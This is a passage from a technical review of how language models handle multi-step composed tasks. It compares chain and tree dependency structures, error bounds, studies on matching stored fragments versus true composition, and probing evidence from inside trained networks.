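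For a supervised comparison, He and colleagues wrote templates for worked solutions and had a program fill in the numbers. The resulting model did well at the trained lengths but much worse on longer problems, where reinforcement learning held up better. Liang and colleagues' supervised models went from three steps to nine with a much smaller drop in performance. The difference may be due to the solution format, since Liang and colleagues' solutions repeat the remaining operations at every step, while He and colleagues' templates include only the current state.

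### Changes of structure and tool calls

He and colleagues also tested the models on different inputs that required the same skills. They varied the order of insertions to make the binary search trees more balanced or more lopsided than in training. The model trained on composed tasks beat the untrained one throughout, but its advantage was largest on balanced trees and smaller on lopsided ones. In a second task, the model had to connect any two numbers that differed by more than a threshold. It had trained with a threshold of 30, and it also beat the untrained model at 10 and 50, though by less at 50, where there are fewer connections.

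The result for search trees shows how much work can go into an insertion treated as "atomic". Inserting the numbers 1 to 7 in increasing order takes 21 comparisons, because each number is compared with all the earlier ones. Inserting them in the order 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7 takes ten, though both orders count as seven steps. The dependency graph is a chain whatever order the values come in, so the result does not concern the graph's shape.

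Transfer was weaker when a task also required a new skill. Practice on ordinary search trees helped only a little with trees of two-dimensional points, and practice on formal problems helped modestly with the same problems written as stories about clinic appointments or space travel.

A small study of tool use showed the same asymmetry. The researchers used requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model turns a user's request into calls to software functions. They trained one version of a model on 300 requests that need one call and another on 300 that need several, then tested both on 300 new requests. Training on single calls did not carry over well to requests that need several. In a typical request that needs several calls, however, a user asks for the weather in several cities. No call depends on another's result, so the dependency graph has no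 arrows between the calls. The study shows that a model may need practice to produce several calls at once, but it provides no evidence about chains or merges.

### A bound on failure

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with their bound on failure at composed tasks. To derive it, they describe each moment in a solution by its decision context, the set of steps ready to carry out, together with their inputs. After 5, 2 and 8 are inserted into the search tree, the context contains only "delete 2 from this tree", just as it would in a single-operation exercise with the same tree.

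Let *q*(*c*) be the share of single-operation exercises with context *c*, and let *e*(*c*) be the model's error rate in that context. The average error on single operations is then ε = Σ *q*(*c*)*e*(*c*). The composed task has *T* steps, and *μ*ₜ(*c*) is the probability that step *t* has context *c*, given that the model has made no earlier mistake.

1. If the final answer is wrong, the model must have made a first mistake somewhere. The probability of failure is therefore at most the sum, over all steps, of the probability of a mistake at that step given none before.
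2. The probability of a mistake at step *t* is Σ *μ*ₜ(*c*)*e*(*c*). This assumes that a context is no harder in the middle of a long task than on its own.
3. Let *M*(*c*) be the sum of *μ*ₜ(*c*) over all steps. The total from the first two steps is then Σ *M*(*c*)*e*(*c*).
4. Let *C*, the coverage factor, be the largest value of *M*(*c*)/*q*(*c*). Since *M*(*c*) is at most *C* × *q*(*c*) for every context, the probability of failure is at most *C* × Σ *q*(*c*)*e*(*c*), which is *C*ε.

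The coverage factor is at least *T*, provided the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake. Each step has exactly one context, so the values of *M*(*c*) add up to *T*, while the values of *q*(*c*) add up to 1. If every ratio were below *T*, the values of *M*(*c*) would add up to less than *T*.

With an error rate of 1% per step and 30 steps, the best possible upper bound on the failure rate is 30%. If errors are independent, the actual failure rate is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. But errors may not be independent, and He and colleagues construct a case in which failure reaches the bound. A model has to insert the numbers 1 to *T* into an empty list, and it gets only the last insertion wrong. Its error rate is 1/*T* on single-operation exercises spread evenly over the *T* insertions, but it always fails the full task.

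Poor coverage can raise the failure rate much more than length can. Suppose 15 of the 30 steps involve a kind of situation that makes up only 5% of the single-operation exercises, and all of the model's errors occur there. An average error of 1% then means an error rate of 20% in those situations. If the errors are independent, the model fails 1 − 0.8^15, or about 96%, of the composed tasks. The coverage factor is at least 15/0.05 = 300, so the bound is at least 300% and excludes no possible failure rate.

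If a mistake at the first step always ruins the answer, the error rate at the first step cannot exceed the failure rate on the whole task, however long the task is. A model that does well on composed tasks must therefore do well on the single operations that can come first in them. The same reasoning applies to later steps if the model usually reaches them without a mistake.

Branching creates a further gap in coverage. In (A + B) × (C − D), the addition and the subtraction are both ready at the start, so the context has two members, while the context in a single-operation exercise always has one. However many single-operation exercises a model practises, *q*(*c*) is zero for any context with two different ready steps, and the ratio *M*(*c*)/*q*(*c*) has no finite value. The bound therefore does not apply, and even perfect accuracy on single operations does not guarantee any level of accuracy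 on the composed task.

He and colleagues connect this gap with the collapse of the version trained on single operations in Level III. The connection is plausible but unproven, because the lack of a guarantee does not show that models find the choice difficult. Either ready step is correct, so a model could always take the leftmost one. The experiments also score only final answers, so they don't show whether solutions went wrong at a choice, at a merge or somewhere else. (The researchers tried asking for intermediate results as well, but this lowered accuracy.)

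### Depth, width and linearity in word problems

*MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2024) generates arithmetic word problems from proof trees. The leaves of a tree are facts in the text, such as how many apples someone has, and each step derives a new quantity. The generator can vary a proof's depth, its width (how many facts it combines) and its linearity. A linear proof is a chain in which each step uses at most one derived result, while a nonlinear proof has some steps that merge two derived results.

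Accuracy fell as proofs became deeper or wider, and more steeply when they were nonlinear. Sentence order also affected accuracy. The scores are now out of date, since they come from 2024 models and early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Testing newer models would not fix another weakness, which Opedal and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Their linear and nonlinear problems use different inference rules, so the nonlinear problems could be harder because of the rules rather than the merges.

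*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, allows a somewhat better comparison. It uses two types of problem from MathGAP. One is a chain in which every step after the first uses the previous result. The other combines all of its facts in a single inference, such as adding up the parts of a whole. A chain of nine steps and a problem with ten facts to combine both take nine arithmetic operations. The table shows the accuracy of four small models on these problems before any further training.

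| Model | Chain of nine steps | Ten facts combined at once |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Both Llama models did better on the chain and both Qwen models did better on the flat problem. If one shape were inherently harder, both families should do worse on it. Differences in training data are a more likely cause. The flat problem is also a plain sum, which a model can work out either as a chain or as a tree.

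Reinforcement learning improved performance on both types of problem well beyond the trained sizes. The smallest Llama model went from 5% to 60% on chains of ten steps, although it had trained on chains of at most five. Supervised training sometimes made models worse at larger flat problems, which agrees with He and colleagues' finding that it carries over poorly to greater lengths. Presenting easy problems first made no consistent difference.

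In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) varied one property of an arithmetic expression at a time. One series used sums of separate products, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5, and another used chains in which each operation changes a running result. All seven models solved every sum of up to 12 products, the longest of which take 12 multiplications and 11 additions. On the chains, most models failed by the seventh step, and none solved any problem with 12 steps. For a given number of operations, the chains were much harder.

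The numbers in the chains also grew much larger, up to 500,000, while each product involved only single digits. Some of the drops are suspiciously abrupt. GPT-4o Mini fell from 100% at four steps to 0% at five, which a gradual build-up of errors cannot produce.

All seven models, whatever their size, broke down between 20 and 30 products. Patil and colleagues attribute this to an architectural limit on working memory, arguing that the model has to keep all the products until it can add them. But the model can add each product to a running total as soon as it computes it, so the memory rank of the sum is 2, however many products it has. The shared threshold could come from something else the runs had in common, such as a cap on response length.

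### Long deductions in current models

Newer tests of depth use logical deduction, and their results seem to conflict. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open models chains of rules such as "if X then Y", with up to 128 steps, and most models stayed close to perfect. But the correct answer to every problem was "True". In another part of the benchmark, where the premises contradict each other, the correct answer is always "Indeterminate", and the models without special training in reasoning scored almost zero. A model that always answered "True" would score 100% on the first part and zero on the second, so the high scores are weak evidence that the models can follow 128 steps.

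Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, avoid this problem by making half of their statements provable and half unprovable. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on proofs up to 22 levels deep. Most were near chance (50%) beyond depth 10, and GPT-5.5, the best, scored 67% at depth 20. Here too, several models mostly gave the same answer. On the deepest problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements.

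The dependency graphs of these proofs are trees, although the paper describes the proofs as linear chains. A typical rule has two conditions, and the model has to prove each of them. The length of a typical problem roughly doubles with every two levels of depth, from 350 tokens at depth 4 to 690 at depth 6, 1,330 at depth 8 and 2,540 at depth 10. The number of steps must grow at a similar rate, so a proof of depth 22 has far more than 22 steps.

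To separate the effect of depth from that of text length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models about statements at different depths within the same set of rules. With about 2,600 tokens of rules, average accuracy fell from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10. Longer text also lowered accuracy, which was 99% at depth 0 with only 133 tokens. Proving a deeper statement from the same rules also takes more steps, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of depth.

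At least one current model can solve long problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about which things are in front of or behind others. With medium or high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 was almost perfect up to size 1,024. At size 2,048 with high effort, it scored 94% on the original wording but 65% on a logically equivalent one.

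### Reconciling the two results on branching

He and colleagues conclude from their three levels that coordinating results across branches is a stronger bottleneck than length or skill switching. However, the levels use different tasks, so equal lengths do not mean equal difficulty. A segment tree for a list of *n* numbers takes 5*n* − 3 steps: *n* − 1 splits, *n* summaries of single numbers, *n* − 1 merges and the assembly of 2*n* − 1 nodes. If length in this task means the number of items in the list, a segment tree of length 30 takes 147 steps, while a chain of length 30 takes 30.

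The product rule predicts much of the pattern in Level III from this difference alone. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 99.9%. On a chain of 30 steps, they would succeed 74% and 97% of the time, a gap of 23 percentage points. The gap would grow to 63 points on a segment tree with 147 steps, where they would succeed 23% and 86% of the time. Depth cannot explain the low scores, because the longest path through this segment tree has only about 12 steps.

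The Countdown comparison is much closer to a matched one, because all four-number solutions take three operations, but it involves a search that favours balanced expressions. Of the 1,152 paths through the search tree for four numbers, 384 end in a balanced expression and 768 in a chain. Each balanced expression appears on two paths, because either pair can be combined first, so a model that tries out expressions has 192 balanced candidates to go through, compared with 768 chains. A segment tree requires no search, because the procedure fixes every split and merge.

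The tasks also differ in how much intermediate information a model must hold. A balanced expression with four numbers merges two computed results once, and each result is a single number. Park and colleagues point out that its depth is two, the same as that of a three-number puzzle. A segment tree over 30 numbers has a memory rank of 4, each stored result is a summary with four entries, and the final answer must list all 59 nodes. Low depth may therefore matter more than retrieval in small expressions, and less in large ones.

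A task with no search provides some evidence for an advantage of low depth. Suau and colleagues generated expression trees for each feasible combination of operator count and depth, up to a depth of six, and had models put the expressions into words. Operator count and depth were both among the main structural predictors of failure. But describing a calculation may be different from carrying one out.

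The models' training also differed. Park and colleagues trained theirs on whole puzzles of every shape, while the version that failed most dramatically in He and colleagues' study had never been trained on a composed task. Its failure shows that training on single operations prepares a model poorly for long procedures with merges. It leaves open whether merges would still be a problem for a model trained equally on both shapes.

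The merge operation used by He and colleagues would allow a properly matched test because it is associative. For the list 3, −4, 5, 2, a model can merge the numbers in pairs and then merge the two results, or start with 3 and merge in one number at a time. Both take three merges and give (6, 6, 7, 7). For 30 numbers, both take 29 merges, but the balanced tree is five merges deep and the chain is 29 deep. If the prompt prescribed the order and asked only for the final summary, both versions would use the same operation the same number of times and have the same answer, and neither would require a search. Higher accuracy on the tree would suggest that depth is the main difficulty, while higher accuracy on the chain would suggest that it is the need to return to earlier results.

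## Do models match stored fragments of a computation?

The chain and tree accounts both assume that a model carries out steps. But a model could also answer correctly because its training data contained the fragment of the dependency graph it needs, along with the result. A model that had stored (2 + 3) × 7 = 35 could solve ((2 + 3) × 7) − 4 with a single subtraction. Its success would depend on which fragments it had stored, and the number of steps would matter only because large fragments appear in the training data less often than small ones.

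### Sub-graphs in the training data

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for this view in *Faith and Fate*. They used three tasks. The first was multiplying numbers with up to five digits. The second was a logic puzzle in which clues determine who lives in which house, with which pet and so on. The third was picking numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without picking two that are next to each other in the list. Dynamic programming solves this third task in one pass through the list by building the solution from solutions to smaller problems.

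For each task, they chose an algorithm and drew its computation as a graph, with a node for every value and arrows from the values used to compute it. For 7 × 49, the algorithm computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6. It then computes 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and joins 34 and 3 to make 343. The graph branches at 63, which supplies a digit and a carry, and merges at 343, which depends on both.

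GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, the older GPT-3 became nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones, even when its training included the worked steps.

To test for matching, Dziri and colleagues took each value in a model's written solution, together with everything the model had computed it from, and counted how often the same sub-graph occurred in the training data. In multiplication and dynamic programming, sub-graphs from problems the model got right were significantly more common in the training data than those from problems it got wrong. They concluded that transformers reduce multi-step reasoning to "linearized subgraph matching".

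The check has a built-in bias, at least as Dziri and colleagues define it. It uses the graph that the model wrote, including any mistakes, whereas the training graphs contain none. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 62, neither this step nor anything computed from it can match the training data. A model that followed the algorithm but made random errors would therefore also have fewer matches on the problems it got wrong. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they could establish only correlations, because they had no access to the models' internal activity.

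Their analysis of errors gives better but still ambiguous evidence. When the fine-tuned model correctly multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from its training, 82.3% of its solutions contained at least one mistake in the written steps. The model can't have reached those answers by following the steps it wrote. The researchers suspect that it had memorised many products, but it could also have computed the answers internally.

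On the other hand, the written graphs usually contained more propagation errors than local errors. A propagation error is a correct step applied to a wrong earlier result, while a local error is a wrong step applied to correct earlier results. A sub-graph that contains a wrong result cannot have been in the training data, so the model must have applied the step to the result it had already written, which looks more like execution than retrieval.

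Propagation errors fit the paper's other explanation, which is that errors accumulate. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability ε, and that a wrong result returns to the right value with probability at most *c*. The chance *s*ₙ of being correct after *n* steps then satisfies

*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*(1 − *s*ₙ₋₁).

As *n* grows, this upper limit approaches *c*/(*c* + ε). With ε = 5% and *c* = 1%, it approaches 17%, whereas the product rule predicts a fall to zero. Error accumulation is an alternative to matching as an explanation, because a model that retrieved a large fragment whole would skip the steps where errors could accumulate.

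Dziri and colleagues also found that models use shortcuts that need neither stored fragments nor the full algorithm. The last digit of 47 × 86 depends only on 7 × 6, and the product's leading digit is closely related to the leading digits of the two numbers. A model can therefore get parts of a product right without working through the graph.

### The same tasks since 2023

Performance on multiplication now depends mainly on whether a model can write out its steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without written reasoning, most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but five-digit ones are too hard for frontier models. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right to 15 significant digits with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal. Small models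 remain much weaker. In *Close enough?* (2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day found that Qwen3.5-2B solved 26.5% of three-digit problems without written steps. They add that commercial models often use software tools for larger calculations.

There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, so a model that multiplies them reliably cannot be retrieving whole products. It may well retrieve single steps such as 7 × 9 = 63. If so, each stored fragment is just an atomic skill, and the matching account is compatible with the other two.

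The mistakes of Qwen3.5-2B also suggest that it does some computation. Of the 3,542 tens digits it got wrong, 92.7% had the right parity (odd or even), compared with about 44% expected by chance. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. If the model had retrieved a wrong product from memory, there would be no obvious reason for the tens digit to have the right parity. Models from the Llama and Gemma families did not show the effect, so Bolton and colleagues may have found something peculiar to Qwen models.

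*OMEGA* contradicts the finding in *Faith and Fate* that models trained on small logic puzzles fail on larger ones. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started at 30% accuracy, on small puzzles of the same kind. Accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained sizes and by 53 points on larger puzzles. GPT-3 in *Faith and Fate* had learned by imitating solutions, so part of its failure may have come from supervised fine-tuning rather than from a limit of transformers. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found that supervised models overfit combinations that are frequent in training, while models trained with reinforcement learning generalised better to new ones.

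### Interchangeable fragments

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines matching more precisely, and under this definition matching can do more. Two fragments count as interchangeable if they have occurred in at least *k* shared contexts and led to the same output in each.

Take problems of the form (A + B) × C, and suppose that the training data contains

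(2 + 3) × 7 = 35

(1 + 4) × 7 = 35

(2 + 3) × 6 = 30.

The first two lines are evidence that "2 + 3" and "1 + 4" are interchangeable. A learner could then infer from the third that (1 + 4) × 6 = 30, without knowing anything about addition. The coverage of a dataset is the set of all problems that such substitutions can reach from the training examples. It depends only on the data, so a program can compute it before training. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation within this coverage. *Faith and Fate* checked only for exact copies of a sub-graph, including its values.

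Ordinary arithmetic offers other ways to generalise, such as knowing that A + B = B + A. To exclude these, Chang and colleagues used functions with random outputs. Their basic task has three input symbols and two functions:

*t* = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃).

Each function is a table with an arbitrary output for every pair of inputs. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch with 50 symbols, using 70% of the entries in each table, which allows about 61,000 different problems. If one shared context is enough to support a substitution, 5,000 training examples cover every test problem, but in practice the networks needed stronger evidence. With 10,000 examples, they learned test problems much faster when more shared contexts supported the substitution. They generalised fully only when the training set reached about 20,000 examples, and the change was abrupt.

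Chang and colleagues prove how the required number of examples, *N*, grows with the number of symbols, *n*. A rough version of the argument has four steps.

1. There are *n*² pairs (*x*₁, *x*₂) and *n* possible intermediate results, so about *n* pairs lead to each result. The training data has to link these pairs to one another through shared contexts.
2. There are *n*³ possible problems, so each occurs in the training data with probability *p* = *N*/*n*³. A context is shared by two pairs with probability *p*², which makes *np*² shared contexts on average.
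3. When that average is small, the chance of at least *k* shared contexts is roughly (*np*²)^*k*.
4. A random network of *n* nodes becomes connected when the probability of each link reaches about 1/*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Setting (*np*²)^*k* equal to 1/*n* gives *N* ≈ *n*^(2.5 − 0.5/*k*).

The exponent is 2 if one shared context is enough and approaches 2.5 as the network needs more of them. Doubling the number of symbols therefore multiplies the required data by 4 to 5.7. The measured exponent was 2.26. Increasing the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters did not lower it.

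### Data requirements of a chain and a tree

The study also compares two further tasks, each with four inputs and three functions. One is a balanced tree, like (A + B) × (C − D), and the other is a chain, like ((A + B) × C) − D. The table shows how fast the amount of data needed for each task grew with the number of symbols.

| Size of network | Exponent for the tree | Exponent for the chain |
|---|---|---|
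| 68 million parameters | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| 96 million parameters | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.17 | 2.60 |

The tree has the lower exponent at every size. The comparison is unusually clean because the networks had no earlier training, did not have to search for a solution and could not benefit from easy operators. But the gap is small compared with the possible error. The researchers checked only that three quarters of each reported dataset size was too little, so each figure could be up to a quarter too high. Their tests ran from 50 to 200 symbols, and an error of that size at one end of the range would change an exponent by about 0.2. The exponent also measures only how fast the data requirement grows, so a lower exponent does not necessarily mean that the tree needs less data at a given size.

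The networks that generalised had learned similar representations for all pairs with the same intermediate result. This is hard to distinguish from composition, because such a network has in effect computed *f*₁ and passed the result to *f*₂, even though its training examples never included the intermediate result. Pattern matching in this sense is better understood as a way to learn composition than as a substitute for it, though learning composition from whole problems takes a lot of data.

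### One input with two paths to the answer

Substitution fails when the same input affects the answer in more than one way. Any two pairs of values for A and B with the same sum are interchangeable in (A + B) × C, but not in (A + B) × B, where 2 + 3 leads to 5 × 3 = 15 and 1 + 4 leads to 5 × 4 = 20. If the inputs are drawn as nodes, the graph of (A + B) × B is not a tree, because two paths run from B to the answer. A dependency graph that shows only the steps does not include these paths, and is still a chain of an addition and a multiplication.

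In the version that Chang and colleagues tested, *f*₂ receives *x*₂ directly as well as the intermediate result and *x*₃, so only pairs with the same *x*₂ can be interchangeable. With 50 symbols, a pair in the basic task shares its intermediate result with about 49 others. In the two-path task, only about one of those also has the same *x*₂, so the data provides far less evidence for any substitution.

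The networks did not generalise fully even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible problems. Neither a network with 1.5 billion parameters nor Mamba, an alternative design that processes its input as a sequence, did any better. One transformer reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had developed separate representations of the same intermediate result for different values of *x*₂, so it had not learned *f*₁ as a reusable step.

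Writing out the intermediate result helped much more in tasks with only one path. When the networks learned to write out each result in turn, the exponent for the three-step chain fell from 2.58 to 1.76. Chains of two, three and five steps then had almost the same exponent, presumably because each step had become a separate lookup. In the two-path task, writing out the steps raised accuracy, but accuracy remained imperfect under training conditions that were sufficient for the basic task.

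Chang and colleagues conclude that multiple paths are a structural barrier, and suggest that this may help explain why language models struggle with complex planning. But the two tasks also differ in the size of the table for *f*₂. With 50 symbols, the table has 2,500 entries in the basic task, where *f*₂ has two inputs, and 125,000 in the two-path task, where it has three. A larger table takes more data to learn even if no input is used twice, and writing down the intermediate result does not make it smaller. A fairer control would give *f*₂ a third input that does not affect *f*₁. If the networks learned that task easily, the second path would be the likely cause of their difficulty with the two-path task.

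The random tables make the result hard to apply to ordinary skills. A person who knows how to multiply can work out (1 + 4) × 4 without having seen that combination of numbers, but a model can only guess an entry in a random table that never occurred in training. The barrier should therefore matter most where a model has learned a skill as a set of separate cases.

### Skills that have to be merged

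*OMEGA* tests recombination differently, because its composed problems often have no step where one skill passes a result to the other. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on two kinds of mathematics problem separately, then tested it on problems that need both. The model usually improved a great deal on the separate skills but little or not at all on the composed problems, where gains were typically about six percentage points.

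One setting combines the greatest common divisor of two integers with finding the roots of a polynomial. A test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of

*x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4.

These factor into (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1. Finding the real roots of each polynomial does not give this answer, because the first has only the root 1 and the second has only the roots 2 and −2. The solver has to recognise that polynomials can also have common divisors and adapt the method for integers to them. No graph of the two trained skills, whether a chain or a tree, represents that change to the method. One can still draw the finished solution as a graph, but its steps are not the skills the model practised.

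Other settings in the benchmark fit the two accounts better. In one, a circle of radius 4 moves so that its centre is at (*t*, *t*²), and the model has to find when the circle first touches the *x*-axis without crossing it. The geometry reduces to the equation *t*² = 4, so the solution is a short chain. In another, the model has to count how many of 625 combinations of parameters make two curves cross at least seven times. In principle this is a very wide tree, with 625 separate problems that feed into one count, although a good solver would look for a shortcut. Results averaged over such different problems are weak evidence about the effect of chain or tree structure.

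The model also had not mastered every skill before it failed to combine them. In the setting that joins polygon geometry to patterns in random words, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on polygons by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but raised accuracy on word patterns only from 6% to 22%. That low accuracy on word patterns is enough to explain the model's failure on the combined problems.

The researchers examined the two settings with the largest gains on combined problems, which were 7.5 and 15 percentage points. Replacing either training skill with a related one made the gain much smaller, and replacing both often eliminated or reversed it. Training on separate skills can help with a combined problem, but apparently only if the skills are close to what the problem needs. This would be expected whether models reuse familiar pieces of solutions or compose skills but have to learn the right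 ones first.

### Recombination with enough coverage

The strongest evidence for recombination comes from much simpler networks. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained multilayer perceptrons, basic networks without attention, on families of artificial tasks. Each family has a set of modules, which are grids of numbers. Each task takes a weighted sum of a few modules and uses the result as the connection strengths of a small network. The perceptron receives an input and a description of the task, and has to predict the small network's output.

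With 16 modules and three in each task, the trained perceptrons explained between 95% and 100% of the variation in outputs for withheld combinations, depending on how the researchers described the task. They did this well even when the description consisted only of example inputs and outputs. As the families grew, the number of training tasks needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks did better as long as they had enough data.

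Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a perceptron can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising each combination would require exponentially more neurons. The proof does not guarantee that training will find this compositional solution.

Scale was not enough without suitable data. Every module had to appear in training, and the modules could not be split into groups that never appeared together. If modules 1 to 8 appear only with one another, and modules 9 to 16 appear only with one another, the training data does not determine what a mixture of the two groups should do. Performance did not suffer when a few modules were especially common, but it dropped when a few were rare.

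These perceptrons needed far less of the task space than the transformers of Chang and colleagues because the perceptrons' tasks are more regular. A module contributes the same grid of numbers wherever it occurs, so a few examples show how it will behave in new combinations, whereas an entry in a random table gives no information about any other entry. Arithmetic operators and string functions follow rules, and in this respect they are more like the modules than the tables.

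The result shows that standard networks can recombine familiar parts without a specialised design. It does not favour a chain or a tree, because the modules are added together in no particular order and no step depends on the result of another. It also leaves open whether language models can recombine parts in long sequences of dependent steps, and Redhardt and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models still had trouble with new combinations.

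### A test to separate matching from composition

Success on a problem outside the coverage of the training data would show that a model can do more than match stored fragments. The experiments by Chang and colleagues could not provide this evidence, because every such problem in their tests used at least one table entry that had never occurred in training. Even a network that composed perfectly would have had to guess, and accuracy stayed at chance, one in 50.

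A better test would use functions that are invented, so that they cannot have appeared in the model's earlier training, and that follow a rule, so that the model can apply them to new inputs. The model would learn every function separately but practise combining only some of them. The test would then combine the remaining functions, on inputs that never occurred in training. No fragment of these problems, and no fragment interchangeable with one, would have appeared in a composed training problem. A model that composes should still solve them, while one that only matches stored fragments should fail. The patterns that Park and colleagues withheld in Countdown cannot serve this purpose, because the model's earlier training included ordinary arithmetic.

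The string-function experiment by Yuan and colleagues comes close to this design. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions from one group, their model solved 64% of pairs from a second group, whose functions it had practised only individually. Stored fragments of composed solutions cannot easily explain that result, even if the duplicated functions inflated the score. The model also cannot have memorised the outputs of single functions, since there are about 141 trillion ten-letter strings alone. But it had probably been trained on a lot of code with nested functions before the experiment, and it wrote out its steps, so it never had to apply more than one function at a time internally.

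Repeating the test without written steps would show whether the network itself can combine the functions. The problems should include a chain and a balanced tree built from the same three functions, and a version that uses one input twice. Failure on the withheld functions would be evidence of matching only if the model could solve problems of the same size and shape with the functions it had practised combining.

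## Evidence from inside trained networks

If a model correctly applied three invented functions without writing any steps, it would have to combine them internally, but its answer would not be enough to determine how. For example, a network could compose a list of permutations one by one or in pairs and get the same result. Accuracy on different problems is only indirect evidence about the procedure, because it also depends on training data, notation and search. Some researchers therefore examine the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer.

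### Probes and interventions

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. A probe is a small classifier or formula that predicts an intermediate result from the activations, such as the value of A + B while the network evaluates (A + B) × C. Most probes are linear so that they can do little calculation themselves. The logit lens, a similar tool that needs no training, passes activations from a middle layer straight to the network's output step, which shows what token the network would write if it stopped there.

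In an intervention, researchers change some of a network's activations and record the effect on its answer. In activation patching, one such intervention, they run the network on two problems and copy activations from one run into the other. Suppose the problems are (2 + 3) × 7 and (1 + 1) × 7. If copying one activation from the first run into the second changes the second answer from 14 to 35, the multiplication must depend on the information in that activation.

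A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Darade and Thorat (2026) give a clear example in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*, where *D* is the digit's position, counted from zero on the right. For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the answer is 15, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. The usual formula is a chain: compute *B*^*D*, divide *N* by it, round down, and take the remainder after division by *B*.

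The networks got 99.83% of new combinations of number and base right. At the token for *D*, linear probes could read both *B*^*D* and the quotient almost perfectly, as if the network were following the chain. The researchers then replaced what the answer tokens read from that position with activations from another problem. If the other problem had a different *D*, the network gave that problem's answer 99.84% of the time. If it had a different *N* or *B*, the answer never changed. Since the quotient depends on both *N* and *B*, the answer tokens were reading only *D* from that position, not the quotient.

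Probes could read some of the intermediate values nearly as well before training, when the weights were random, as after it. A search for other routes suggested that the network keeps information about *N*, *B* and *D* mostly separate and combines it only near the output. The search gives little support to the chain in the formula, though it does not rule out other ways the network could compute the answer.

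### Permutations in pairs

Transformers can in principle replace a chain of *n* steps with about log *n* layers of regrouping. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved this and tested whether training finds such solutions. For each of 19 automata, they trained networks with one to 16 layers to give the automaton's state after every input in a sequence of 100. The best network for each automaton exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length. No network had more than 16 layers, so none could have processed the 100 inputs one per layer.

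Liu and colleagues call any solution with far fewer layers than steps a shortcut. They did not claim to know which shortcuts their networks had learned, and a shortcut need not be a tree of pairs. For parity, a single layer can count all the ones at once and then check whether the count is even. The networks failed on sequences whose number of ones had been rare in training, which suggests that they did something like this.

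The transformers' accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training, while a recurrent network's stayed perfect. The transformers matched it once they learned to write out each state and attend mainly to recent tokens. The chain was therefore more reliable, but the transformers used it only when the training format favored it.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, identified the shortcuts more precisely for one task, in which a network reads 100 permutations of three or five objects and gives the arrangement after each one. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. They compared four algorithms that a transformer might use, each of which would produce a different pattern of probe results.

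| Algorithm | What the layers do | Where a probe can read the current arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Add one permutation per layer | At one more position after each layer |
| Parallel | Solve the whole sequence in a fixed number of layers | At every position after those layers |
| Associative | Combine neighbouring groups, which double in length | At about twice as many positions after each layer |
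| Parity-associative | Find the parity first, then the rest by grouping | As for the associative algorithm, but parity is readable early |

The parity of a permutation is even or odd, depending on whether the permutation takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps. A network can easily compute the parity of a whole sequence of permutations because it only needs to count the odd ones.

Patching provides a second test. The researchers changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changes the final answer. They then restored the original activations at one layer, from the start of the sequence up to a chosen position. The original answer returns only if the restored part includes the position that, at that layer, carries the first permutation's effect towards the end. In a sequence of eight, the sequential algorithm moves this effect to positions 2, 3 and 4 after one, two and three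 layers, while the associative algorithm moves it to positions 2, 4 and 8.

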